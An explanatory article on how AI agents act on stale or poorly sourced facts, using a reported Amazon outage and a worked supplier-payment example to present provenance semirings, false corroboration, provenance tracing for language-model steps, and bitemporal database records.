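# Provenance and staleness of the facts AI agents act on

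## How an agent comes to act on a retrieved fact

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Agents pay invoices, send messages, book travel, delete files and deploy code, which requires looking up facts such as an account number, a delivery address or the current version of a procedure. The provenance of a fact is the record of the sources and steps it came from. A fact is stale if it was once true or properly accepted but no longer is at the time of use. When a program that only answers questions relies on a stale fact, a reader may still catch the wrong answer, but an agent that relies on one may move money or erase data.

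### The Amazon incident of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week. One involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to Amazon's 11 March statement, *Correcting the Financial Times report about recent Amazon.com service incidents and AI*. Amazon said that this was the only one of the incidents to involve AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error by an engineering team, and its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have.

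Press reports describe a wider problem. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the Financial Times's account of internal documents for a meeting on 10 March. The documents described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that the site had four severe incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout and prices for six hours. Somebody had deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting.

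The accounts conflict partly because they cover different periods. Amazon was discussing one week's outages, while the internal document described a pattern that went back to the third quarter. The accounts do contradict each other on approval rules. According to the Financial Times, a senior vice president wrote that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denies introducing any such requirement. It is also unclear which outage the wiki advice contributed to. Roytburg's headline links the advice to the website crash, but Amazon did not say which incident it was and had earlier attributed the large outage to "a software code deployment".

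Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that, by Amazon's own account, the tool read stale documentation and gave bad advice, which an engineer followed in a system with too few safeguards. The objection is fair, because calling the cause "unrelated to AI" fits that account only if "cause" means the reason the damage spread, and not the reason the engineer made the change.

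The tool gave advice, and the engineer decided and acted, perhaps with the chance to open the wiki page and see how old it was. (Amazon's statement gives neither the age of the page nor the wording of the advice.) The incident is therefore weak evidence about what agents do on their own. It does show how an old page can affect a live system when somebody trusts an inference drawn from it. An agent with permission to make the change could do so without an engineer's involvement, unless its designers required it.

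### From source to action

A supplier payment makes the path easier to follow. An agent must pay an invoice from Northgate Ltd, and the paying company holds these facts:

| Fact | Content | Valid | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | The supplier register gives account 41 for Northgate | From 1 January up to 1 June | 3 January |
| q | A signed bank letter gives the same account | From 1 March up to 1 September | 2 March |
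| m | The Northgate on the invoice is the Northgate in both records | No end date | 5 June |

"Up to 1 June" means 31 May is the last day. The agent decides on 8 June and pays into account 41 on 10 June. On 12 June the company records a notice that Northgate's account changed to 88 on 1 June.

The process begins with retrieval, in which software searches documents or queries a database to find material for the model. Information about a fact's source and date can be lost at this step. A query that requests only the account number from the register returns "41", without the dates in the same row. A document search usually returns a passage instead of the whole document, so the line with the account number can arrive without the letterhead, signature or date. The usual tests of retrieval do not penalise these omissions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of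 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that benchmarks generally score whether the right content comes back. A system can pass by returning a correct value that it had no permission to use for that person or task.

The software next places the result in the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this text to go on. If the context contains only the sentence "Northgate's account is 41", it doesn't show whether 41 came from the register or the bank letter. It also lacks the period from 1 January to 1 June and the link between this Northgate and the one on the invoice. Two passages that both give 41 will look like two confirmations, even if the writer of one copied the other.

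*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measures the effect of such a loss when one model passes its findings to the next step as plain text. It uses 100 scenarios about invented places and things. In each, several web pages repeat a claim that comes from a single weak source. In one scenario, every page says that a town called Veramoor was founded in 1204, a date that comes from an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged 97 of the 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. When GPT-4o's own label was attached to the summary, the number fell to 3.

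The model had therefore made the right judgement, but it was lost in the handoff. A newer model at the receiving end might treat an unsourced sentence with more caution, but it cannot recover the forum post from a summary that omits it. Adding a short label fixed most of the problem, even without the original pages. The label has to be right, though, and a confident wrong label would be passed on just as easily.

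Agents also keep memory, text or data that the software stores after one task and supplies again in later ones. Suppose the agent paid Northgate in May and stored "Northgate: account 41". In June it may retrieve its own note and never open the register. Ding and colleagues describe what a fuller note would hold. Besides the value itself, their stored item carries:

- the authority under which it may influence an action;
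- its scope, meaning the users, tasks and times it is for;
- the rules for revising it;
- its provenance;
- a link to the decisions it has influenced;
- its type, such as evidence, preference or executable commitment;
- a timestamp.

Most memory systems, they found, represent only the value explicitly.

Some memory systems, however, do link stored items to their sources. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which compares the designs of several systems, reports that Supermemory and Hindsight keep such a link, while Mem0 overwrites or deletes old facts and loses their provenance on update. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, so it is better evidence that the designs differ than of which one works best. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, recommends that each memory item carry its source, the time it was written, its update history and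 any event that invalidated it.

Stored text can obscure which thing a remark refers to, as well as where the remark came from. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that must work out how many screenplays a woman named Joanna has written. Its memory holds remarks from different conversations about a first screenplay, a later project and a recent piece of work. From these alone, the assistant may count one screenplay several times, because nothing in memory connects mentions of the same screenplay. Flat text also doesn't distinguish what somebody told the assistant from what the assistant inferred.

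Jin and colleagues built a memory system, MEMIR, that stores verbatim evidence separately from the claims drawn from it and requires every claim to point to some evidence. On 400 questions about very long dialogues, it averaged 48.3 points out of 100, against 40.7 for the best of five other systems. The gap was widest on questions where the right response was to admit not knowing (37.5 against 25). On questions that required resolving contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6. MEMIR also searches its memory differently, so provenance may not explain the whole gain, and with an average below 50 the system could still be making many errors.

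To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that other software executes. A payment request would typically have fields for the recipient, the account and the amount, but none for the bank letter or its expiry date unless the designer adds them. Old information can also enter at this point without a new search. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can silently fill in the details of a tool call, and that a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

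The commit is the moment the action takes effect in an outside system, here on 10 June, when the payment goes through. The bank now has a record of a transfer to account 41, which need not include the company's reasons for choosing that account. Ding and colleagues point out that payments, messages and deletions often have no literal undo, since the agent does not own the system it has changed. Somebody can ask for the money back, but that is a new action, which can itself fail.

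### What a bare sentence leaves open

"Northgate's account is 41" is a perfectly clear sentence, and still no basis for a payment. It leaves four questions open:

1. Who says so?
2. About whom?
3. True for what period?
4. Is this source allowed to settle the matter?

For the Northgate payment, the register and the bank letter are separate answers to "who says so?" Either would support account 41 without the other, but each needs fact m before it bears on this invoice. Database theorists can express this difference between alternative sources and a fact that both require as a kind of algebra. Fact m is the answer to "about whom?" A matching name would be a poor substitute for it, since two companies can share a name and one company can appear under several.

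The dates give the period for which each fact is true. By 8 June the register entry had expired but the letter had not. The table also gives the day the company recorded each fact. Database designers call this the transaction time, as distinct from the valid time, which is the period when the fact holds in the world.

The table does not answer the last question. The company's rules determine whether a bank letter may settle where the company sends its money, regardless of the letter's accuracy or relevance. If Northgate's rules accept a signed bank letter, the agent had an in-date basis for account 41 on 8 June. If they accept only the register, it had none and should have asked. A model that sees only the sentence itself cannot tell which case applies.

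Authority is also the least studied of these matters. Ding and colleagues coded their 435 works for six properties of stored information and found authority in 72, the fewest, compared with 160 for mutability (whether and how an item may change). They offer a sceptic's explanation, that many agents work for a single user in a high-trust setting, where detailed permissions would add overhead and prevent few problems. This is reasonable for an assistant that remembers a favourite restaurant, but much less so for one that pays suppliers.

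### Why a correct outcome is not enough

Correct results, such as invoices reaching the right accounts, don't show that an agent handled its facts well, because an outcome can be right for reasons unrelated to the agent's care. In Jiao and colleagues' example of the invented town, the guess on the forum may happen to be correct, but the answer that calls it widely documented is still a failure of provenance.

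Suppose Northgate had never changed its account. The payment of 10 June would have arrived, and a check of the bank statement would have found nothing wrong. The result would have been the same whether the agent had read the bank letter and confirmed which Northgate it was dealing with, or had used the expired register entry, a note left over from May, or the account of a supplier whose name it had confused with Northgate's and whose account number happened to match. These procedures produce the same payment on that day but will produce different ones later, when an account changes or two account numbers do not match.

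Ding and colleagues observe that tests of agents in realistic software count an irreversible action as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later proves stale or unauthorised. Some tests check more than task completion. τ-bench, for example, has agents serve simulated users and fails an action that breaks a stated policy, even if the action completes the task. Ding and colleagues want evaluators to also check whether each change to an agent's stored information was legitimate. This would distinguish work that is only correct from work that is also governed, meaning done under rules that somebody can check.

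An agent can also make a wrong payment after reasoning correctly from its records. In the actual case, the payment went to account 41, which Northgate had stopped using on 1 June. But on 8 June the bank letter had not expired, fact m linked it to the invoice, and the company had no record that contradicted either. An agent that answered every question correctly from those records, under rules that accept such letters, would also have chosen account 41.

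## Where a fact came from, and how sources combine

The case for account 41 needed the match m between the supplier and the invoice, and either the register entry p or the bank letter q. A list of the three facts would lose that structure. If the company later finds that the register entry was wrong, it needs the structure to work out whether the payment still had a basis. Database researchers have long studied the same problem for the rows a query returns, and they distinguish several kinds of provenance by how much of the structure each keeps.

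### Four kinds of provenance

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the differences with the database of an imaginary travel portal. Four of its rows are enough here:

| Row | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| t3 | Tours | BayTours, San Francisco, cable car, $50 |
| t5 | Tours | BayTours, Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
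| t6 | Tours | BayTours, Monterey, boat, $400 |

A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The database joins the two tables, which means that it pairs each agency with its own tours. It then keeps the boat tours and returns "BayTours, 415-1200". The provenance of that answer can take four forms:

| Kind | Question | For "BayTours, 415-1200" |
|---|---|---|
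| Lineage | Which rows contributed? | t1, t5, t6 |
| Why-provenance | Which sets of rows are each enough? | {t1, t5} and {t1, t6} |
| How-provenance | How did the query combine the rows? | t1·t5 + t1·t6 |
| Where-provenance | Which cell did the query copy a value from? | For the phone number, the phone cell of t1 |

Why-provenance consists of witnesses, which are sets of rows that each suffice to produce the answer. It therefore shows that a single boat tour would have been enough, which lineage doesn't reveal. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced the distinction between why- and where-provenance. How-provenance is an expression in which a plus sign separates alternatives and a multiplication sign joins rows that the query used together.

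In this example the expression adds nothing to the list of witnesses, but it does when a query uses the same row twice. Suppose a second query asks for every city where an agency offers tours, assuming that agencies also offer tours in their home city. For San Francisco, t1 supplies both the phone number and the home city, so the how-provenance is t1² + t1·t3. The witnesses are {t1} and {t1, t3}, which don't show that t1 was used twice. Cheney and colleagues show that you can always work out why-provenance from how-provenance, but not the other way round.

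Where-provenance tracks where a value was copied from, so it can miss rows that the answer depends on. If the boat-tour query takes the agency's name from the tours table instead of the agencies table, the answer stays the same, but the where-provenance of "BayTours" becomes the name cells of t5 and t6. Row t1 is still part of every witness but is no longer in the name's where-provenance. Similarly, in the Northgate payment, the where-provenance of "41" is a cell in the register and a line in the bank letter. It leaves out fact m because no digit of the account number came from m. A source link beside a number usually gives where-provenance, so someone who follows the link can confirm that the register contains 41 and still pay the wrong Northgate.

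### Annotated rows and the laws they obey

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced the algebraic form of how-provenance in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They noticed that several calculations database researchers had invented separately followed the same pattern. Each calculation attached an annotation to every row. The annotation could be a condition for the row being present, the number of copies of the row, a random event or a set of row labels. Queries combined these annotations in only two ways, one for alternative ways of deriving a result and one for rows used together to derive it.

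Green and colleagues therefore start from any set K of annotations with an addition, a multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1. A K-relation is a table in which every possible row has an annotation from K, and only finitely many have one other than 0. A row with annotation 0 is absent. The operations of a query then act on annotations as follows:

- A union of two tables adds the annotations of identical rows: (R₁ ∪ R₂)(t) = R₁(t) + R₂(t).
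- A projection, which drops columns, adds the annotations of all rows that become identical.
- A join multiplies the annotations of the two rows it pairs: (R₁ ⋈ R₂)(t) = R₁(t₁) · R₂(t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the parts of t that belong to each table.
- A selection multiplies a row's annotation by 1 if the row passes the test and by 0 if it fails.

Addition and multiplication of annotations must also each give the same result in any order and any grouping. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 must change nothing, and multiplying by 0 must give 0. Multiplication must distribute over addition, so that a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. Mathematicians call a structure with these properties a commutative semiring. It works like school arithmetic with whole numbers, without subtraction.

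These laws matter because database software rearranges queries to run them faster, for instance by joining tables in a different order, and a rearrangement should not alter the provenance. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of rearrangements preserves the annotations if and only if K is a commutative semiring. They left two familiar laws of sets off the list, a + a = a and a·a = a, because both fail when the annotations are counts. The first fails, for example, because adding a table to itself doubles the count of every row.

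A database can record provenance in full by giving each source row its own token and having queries calculate with the tokens as variables. The provenance of each result is then a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Each term stands for a way of deriving the result. Its exponents show how many times that derivation used each row, and its coefficient shows how many derivations used the same rows the same number of times.

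### Two results from the same rows

Green and colleagues illustrate what the polynomials add with a small table and a query that pairs the table with itself. Two of its rows matter here:

| Token | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query pairs a left row with a right row whenever their second columns agree, and again whenever their third columns agree. A row can pair with itself. For each pair, the query keeps the left row's first column and the right row's third column.

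For the result (d, e), the left row must be r, the only row that begins with d. Matching on the second column pairs r with itself, which gives r². Matching on the third column pairs r with itself and with s, which gives r² + rs, for a total of 2r² + rs. For the result (f, e), the left row must be s, and the same steps give 2s² + rs.

Both results have the same lineage, the rows r and s. (Green and colleagues call this flat set "why-provenance", but later authors use that name for sets of witnesses, which would distinguish the two results because {r} alone suffices for one and {s} alone for the other.) Suppose someone stops trusting r and sets it to 0. Then 2r² + rs becomes 0, so (d, e) has no support left, while 2s² + rs becomes 2s², so (f, e) still has two derivations that don't use r. Distrusting s has the opposite effect. An agent that had stored only the lineage would have to treat the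 two results alike, so it would either discard a supported result or keep an unsupported one.

The polynomial depends on how the query is written. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a query that simply copies a row has provenance t, while an equivalent query that also needlessly joins the table to itself has provenance t² + t·t′. Equivalent queries all have the same minimal witnesses, which are the witnesses that contain no smaller witness. When two agents reach the same answer by different searches, it is therefore better to compare their minimal witnesses than their polynomials.

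### One calculation, many uses

The central result of the theory lets a system calculate the polynomial once and decide later what to use it for. Let R be a table with annotations from some semiring K, and let R̄ be the same table with a token in place of each annotation. Let v be the assignment that gives each token its original annotation, and let Eval_v be the operation that puts those values into a polynomial and works out the result in K. For every query q built from the operations above, Green and colleagues prove the factorisation theorem:

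q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄))

Running the query on the annotations gives the same result as running it on tokens and substituting the annotations afterwards. This works because the query only adds and multiplies, and substitution preserves sums and products. If the example table holds five copies of row r and one of row s, then 2r² + rs is 55 and 2s² + rs is 7. Counting the duplicates directly gives the same numbers.

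For the Northgate payment, the register and the match give one term, pm, and the letter and the match give another, qm. By the distributive law,

pm + qm = m(p + q)

The factored form makes it plain that everything depends on m. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, lists semirings for several practical questions, and the table applies them to this expression with invented values. (The annotations can also be time intervals, but for now all three facts count as current.)

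| Purpose | + means | · means | Values of p, q, m | m(p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | or | and | no, yes, yes | yes |
| Number of derivations | sum | product | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Clearance needed | the lower level | the higher level | confidential, secret, public | confidential |
| Cost of checking | the smaller | sum | $1, $20, $5 | $6 |
| Confidence | the larger | product | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.72 |

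The clearance row shows why a system must track alternatives as well as joint use. A log of everything the agent read would include the secret letter, so a cautious rule would treat the account number as secret too. But someone with confidential clearance could derive the number from the register and the match without seeing the letter.

Deleting a source means setting its token to zero. If the company withdraws the register entry, m(0 + q) = mq, so account 41 still has support from the letter. If the invoice came from a different Northgate, 0·(p + q) = 0, so account 41 has no support, even though both records of the account number are accurate. Truth maintenance is the task of finding every other conclusion that must also be removed.

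Existing database systems implement these methods. *ProvSQL* (2025) describes a PostgreSQL add-on that rewrites ordinary queries so that they carry provenance, then computes probabilities from the result. Tannen puts the overhead of an earlier system, ORCHESTRA, at about 30%. Where-provenance requires also recording which column each value came from. This slows every query, so ProvSQL's *where provenance* manual page recommends turning it on only when needed.

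### False corroboration

The confidence of 0.72 in the table is for the better of the two routes. A company deciding whether to pay would rather know the probability that at least one route holds. Probabilities can't be put directly into the polynomial, because their sum can exceed 1, as in 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44. Green and colleagues instead let each token stand for an event, "this record is right". Addition then means that at least one event occurs, and multiplication means that all of them do. They calculate the probability only after combining the events.

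Suppose p, q and m are independent, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. At least one of the two records is right with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The match must also hold, so the support for account 41 has probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792.

It is easy to mistake the two routes for independent ones. Each has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so treating them as independent gives a combined probability of 1 − 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.9216. The correct figure can't exceed 0.8, because both routes need the same match, which has probability 0.8. The chance of having no valid support is 20.8%, but the mistaken calculation puts it below 8%. If the company lets its agent pay without human approval when the probability is above 90%, the agent would send the money solely because of this mistake.

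This is false corroboration, where support looks stronger than it is because routes that appear separate share a source. In the Northgate case, the routes share m. If the bank clerk had copied the account number from Northgate's entry in the register, the letter would also carry the token p, and the support would be pm + pm = 2pm. The coefficient 2 correctly counts two derivations, but the number has only one source, and the probability is 0.72. Counting documents that agree is a cruder form of the same error, as with the invented town whose founding date appeared on several web pages but came from a single forum post.

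An agent can also mistake its own notes for independent evidence. If its stored note from May, "Northgate: account 41", came from the register, the note should carry the register's token, p. If the software treats the note as a new source with its own token, n, the support becomes m(p + q + n), and the probability rises only slightly, to 0.7992. The error does more harm when the company later withdraws both the register entry and the letter. The support should then be zero, but the software still has mn, so the agent keeps its old conclusion because of its own note.

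Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, measured how much such repetition shifts a language model's judgment. They wrote artificial yes-or-no problems, such as whether a valve is in a given position. Each problem listed how many past measurements each source had got right and wrong, which left the source's true reliability uncertain. It then gave a series of reports, and the prompt labelled each one as either introducing an observation or relaying an earlier one. By the rules of probability, only the distinct observations should count, however many reports mention them.

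They first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to give the right probabilities for individual problems. They then added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous score. The relays contained no new evidence, so the score should not have changed. On average it moved by 1.0 unit of log-odds in Qwen and 1.1 in Phi. A shift of 1.0 would move a score of 50% to about 73% or 27%.

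A second training method penalised the models for changing their score when a report added no evidence, and required them to change it by the right amount after a new observation, whatever relays had come before it. The drift after eight relays fell to 0.09 in Qwen and 0.12 in Phi. A model could achieve that by ignoring all reports, so Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of reports with the same author and stated result, where one was a copy and the other a new measurement. On a scale where 1 means that a model distinguished the two by exactly the right amount, Qwen rose from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi from 0.07 to 0.77.

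The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, they chose only between "yes" and "no", and every label about which report copied which was present and correct. Larger models may do better without special training. The first result is still a warning to designers who plan to write "copied from the register" into the prompt and expect the model to account for the copying. Software that carries tokens need not rely on the model for this, because the event calculation counts p once no matter how many documents repeat it. Detecting that a document is a copy is harder, and neither the algebra nor the training method does it.

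### Negation, totals and loops

The operations so far only add support. Real payment rules also contain exceptions, such as "pay the account on record unless the supplier has sent notice of a change". On 8 June the company had no such notice, and that absence was part of the support for account 41, but an absent row has no token. Deletion also works differently under this rule, because deleting a notice would create support for the old account instead of removing it.

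Some researchers add a restricted subtraction called monus, which stops at zero, so 5 monus 3 is 2 and 3 monus 5 is 0. This covers queries of the form "rows in this table but not in that one", but it does not preserve the reason for a result. If no notice is on file, the support for account 41 is m(p + q) monus 0, which equals m(p + q) and keeps no record of the search for a notice. Tannen concluded in 2017 that it was "still not clear how to track negative information".

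A year later Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, proposed giving each such fact two tokens, one for the fact and one for its absence. They rewrite a rule so that every "not" applies to a single fact, then add and multiply as before. If c̄ stands for "no notice of change on file", the support for the payment becomes m(p + q)c̄. When the company records the notice on 12 June, c̄ becomes zero, and so does the support. The method requires a fixed, finite list of possible facts, so the designer has to decide beforehand which absences matter. That seems manageable for payments, because only a few absences are relevant (no change of account, no fraud alert, no cancelled order).

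Totals cause a different difficulty, because deleting one source can change a total without removing it. If the company owes Northgate $400 on one invoice and $600 on another, deleting the second invoice changes the total from $1,000 to $400. A token attached to the total cannot represent that change, so the total has to become an expression in which each amount keeps its own token. Tannen reports an extension of the theory that does this with moderate storage overhead.

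A recursive query, which feeds its results back in, can derive the same fact in infinitely many ways. Green and colleagues give the example of a table of links in which one row, s, links a point to itself. A query that follows any number of links can go round this loop forever, so the provenance is the infinite series s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + … . *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) describes this as unnatural for some purposes and compares several alternative definitions. Some keep only the shortest derivations, and others exclude derivations in which a fact helps to derive itself.

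The loop is harmless for many questions about trust or cost, because the annotations then obey the absorption law, a + ab = a. Under this law, a route that uses everything in another route and something more adds nothing. Tannen notes that an endless series then shrinks to a finite polynomial, in this case to s. The law also prevents an agent that consults its own notes from counting them as extra support, provided the notes kept their tokens. If the agent rederives account 41 from the May note and some other record x, the support p + px reduces to p.

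### Steps done by a language model

The greatest limit of this method is that it can't trace facts through a language model as it can through a database query. An agent may have a model read the bank letter and extract the account number, decide whether two names refer to one company, or condense ten pages into a paragraph. Nobody knows what computation the model performs in these steps, so nobody can follow the plus and times signs through them.

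A designer could ask the model which sentences it relied on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o on five sets of questions about scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, contracts and medical research. GPT-4o listed the sentences behind each answer, then answered the same question again using only those sentences. The second answer was equivalent to the first in 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the set. Selecting the tenth of the text most similar to the question did no better, at 49% to 78%.

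Their own method, BLIP, turns this check into the definition. Let T be the text, Q the question, L the model and A = L(T, Q) its answer. A selection P of sentences from T is verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to A. It is minimal if removing any one sentence from P changes the answer. BLIP searches for such a selection in three steps:

1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer.
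2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the answer reappears. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a faster search that repeatedly halves the range.
3. It deletes sentences from what remains, singly or in growing batches, and keeps every deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. It repeats this until no sentence can go.

Lin and colleagues prove that the outcome is always minimal. They also guarantee that no smaller part of the selection would be sufficient, but only for tasks where some chain of sufficient selections grows one sentence at a time up to the full text. In their tests, 97% to 99% of tasks had this property. When they added random sentences from the document to sufficient selections, the answer stayed the same 88% to 94% of the time on average. It would always stay the same in the positive query language, where an extra row never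 removes a result, but a model can change its answer because of text unrelated to the question.

The guarantee also depends on judging whether two answers are equivalent. When the wording differs, BLIP uses a language model to decide, which was correct on about 94% of 2,000 test pairs.

BLIP keeps searching until a selection reproduces the answer, so the fact that its selections did so in every test is weak evidence of their quality. A test on tables is more informative, because Lin and colleagues knew which rows each answer needed. Over 200 questions, BLIP never missed a needed row and returned exactly the right rows for 96% to 100% of questions, depending on the set. Three models that had to name the rows themselves managed 58% to 83%. In a small study, eight people used the selections to check answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and company accounts. They rated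 BLIP's selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages from a similarity search. One participant said that one of those passages "looks more like a search result than provenance".

On the five sets of text questions, the selections came to between 3% and 11% of the text. Finding one with BLIP took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question, so a checked answer costs a little over twice as much as an unchecked one, a trivial increase for a supplier payment. These figures exclude ranking the blocks, which Lin and colleagues did in advance. Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text instead cost over 100 times as much as the question and took more than two hours for a scientific paper.

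Verifiable provenance gives the company less than it may appear to. It is a selection of text that is enough for the model to produce the same answer again. If the answer was wrong, the selection reproduces the mistake. Even when the answer is right, the selection may not support it. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper appeared, where one minimal selection was a bibliography entry for a different paper from the same year. They conclude that only a person can tell such a selection from a real justification. The problem is more obvious with questions about averages or absences. For example, the number 3 alone is a minimal selection for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

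BLIP may discard the match m for the same reason. Suppose a model is given the register, the letter and the evidence that links this Northgate to the invoice, and is asked which account to pay. It may well still answer "41" when given only the register line. BLIP would then return only p, because the model can produce the number without m, although the company needs m to justify the payment. Participants in the study had a similar problem with a police record. The selected text named an officer as "involved" in an incident, which was enough for the model to answer but left the reader unsure whether the officer had used force.

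A minimal selection is also a single witness, like one term of the polynomial. If BLIP returns the register and the match, the company has pm but no record of qm. When the register entry expires, the payment will seem to have lost its basis even though the letter still supports it. An extended version looks for several selections but isn't guaranteed to find them all, and its cost rises from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the question as the number of selections goes from one to five. BLIP also covers only one model call, while an agent may make dozens before it pays.

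One way to connect such calls to the algebra is to give the model's step its own token. If a model extracted the account number from both the register and the letter, the support is ℓm(p + q), where ℓ stands for "the model reads these documents correctly". If the company discovers that the model confuses 1 and 7 in scanned documents, it can set ℓ to zero and see which conclusions lose their support. The shared token also prevents another case of false corroboration, since the same model can make the same mistake in both readings. If ℓ has a probability of 0.95, the support drops from 0.792 to about 0.752.

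Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, propose a stricter rule for retrieval systems, under which anything a language model asserts remains a hypothesis, whatever its confidence score. A certified fact requires either admitted evidence from a source or a derivation that software can check. They prove that replacing every learned component would leave this standard unchanged, though they have not tested the design in practice. The rule would keep a misread digit out of the certified records, but an account number extracted from a scanned letter would also stay uncertified until a person or a check independent of the model confirmed it.

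## When a fact is true and when it was recorded

The register entry had expired nine days before the payment, and the notice that the company recorded on 12 June showed that the bank letter was out of date too. Yet the entry, the letter and the match all counted as equally current in the expression m(p + q). Tracking whether facts are current requires both a valid time and a transaction time for each one.

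### Valid time and transaction time

Richard Snodgrass and Ilsoo Ahn published a taxonomy of time in databases in 1985, and specialists later agreed on common definitions. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as "the time when the fact is true in the modeled reality". Users normally supply the valid time, because a database cannot observe a supplier changing banks. Valid time can be in the future, as when a supplier announces a change for next month.

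Transaction time is the period during which the database holds the fact as current. It starts when someone stores the fact and ends when someone withdraws or replaces it, although the old row stays in the database. The database sets both dates, and nobody can alter them afterwards, since that would falsify the history of what the database contained. A table with one valid time and one transaction time per row is bitemporal.

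Most systems write both periods as half-open intervals, [start, end), which include the start and exclude the end. If account 41 is valid for [1 March, 1 June) and account 88 from 1 June, exactly one of them applies on each day. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026), a design for agent memory, counts two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and predicate (Northgate, account), different objects (41 and 88), and valid times that share at least one instant. Accounts 41 and 88 don't contradict each other, because the first interval excludes the instant at which the second starts.

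SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has supported both kinds of time since its 2011 version. Users record valid time in an "application-time period", and the database records transaction time in "system-versioned" tables.

An agent also comes across dates that are neither. Suppose the bank wrote its letter to the company on 26 February, and a colleague told the agent on 4 June that Northgate's account was 41. The same fact then has five dates or periods:

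| Kind of date | For the bank letter | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 26 February | The bank wrote the letter |
| Valid time | 1 March up to 1 September | Account 41 applied, according to the letter |
| Transaction time | From 2 March | The company's database held the letter as current |
| Mention | 4 June | A colleague told the agent about the account |
| Retrieval | 8 June | The agent looked it up |

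The retrieval date is the easiest to misread, because a fact that an agent looks up today may have expired last week. The mention date causes trouble in systems that learn from conversations. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) describes a memory organised by when events happened instead of when the user mentioned them, and Wang credits this separation with a 12.2-point gain in accuracy on tests of long conversations. In *Time and Space*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who buys a ticket on 26 January for a journey on 28 January. A system with a single timestamp would confuse whether the trip was still planned on 27 January with whether the user knew about it before paying.

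### Northgate with four timestamps

When the notice arrives, the company could simply change the end date of the bank letter to 1 June. It would then have no record that it had ever expected the letter to hold until September. A bitemporal update instead ends the old row's transaction time and adds new rows, which leads to this table:

| Fact | Account | Valid from | Valid up to | On record from | On record up to |
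|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, register entry | 41 | 1 January | 1 June | 3 January | open |
| q, bank letter | 41 | 1 March | 1 September | 2 March | 12 June |
| q, corrected | 41 | 1 March | 1 June | 12 June | open |
| c, notice of change | 88 | 1 June | open | 12 June | open |

The register entry needed no correction because it already ended on 1 June. The match m has been on record since 5 June. Here it is assumed to be true throughout and to cover the notice and the other two records.

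An as-of query takes two dates, a day v in the world and a day t in the life of the database. It returns every row for which

valid from ≤ v < valid up to, and on record from ≤ t < on record up to.

A query for the account on 10 June, as known that day, returns 41. The register entry is no longer valid, and the corrected letter and the notice are not yet on record, so only the original letter qualifies. As known on 12 June, the same query returns 88, because the original letter is off the record and the corrected one stopped being valid on 1 June, which leaves only the notice. For 31 May, the query returns 41 as known on either date, so the notice gives no reason to doubt payments the company made in May.

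If the company's rules accept a signed bank letter, the agent made a reasonable mistake. If the company had instead recorded the notice on 7 June, its records would have shown 88 as the account for 10 June when the agent decided on 8 June. A payment to 41 would then mean that the agent had either not checked the records or ignored what it found.

A database that kept only one kind of time could not distinguish these cases. With valid time alone, the corrected table would show 88 from 1 June whether the notice came on 7 June or 12 June, and the agent would look careless in both cases. With transaction time alone, the table would show 41 until 12 June and 88 afterwards. The payment would look correct, and nobody would know to search for other payments to the old account since 1 June.

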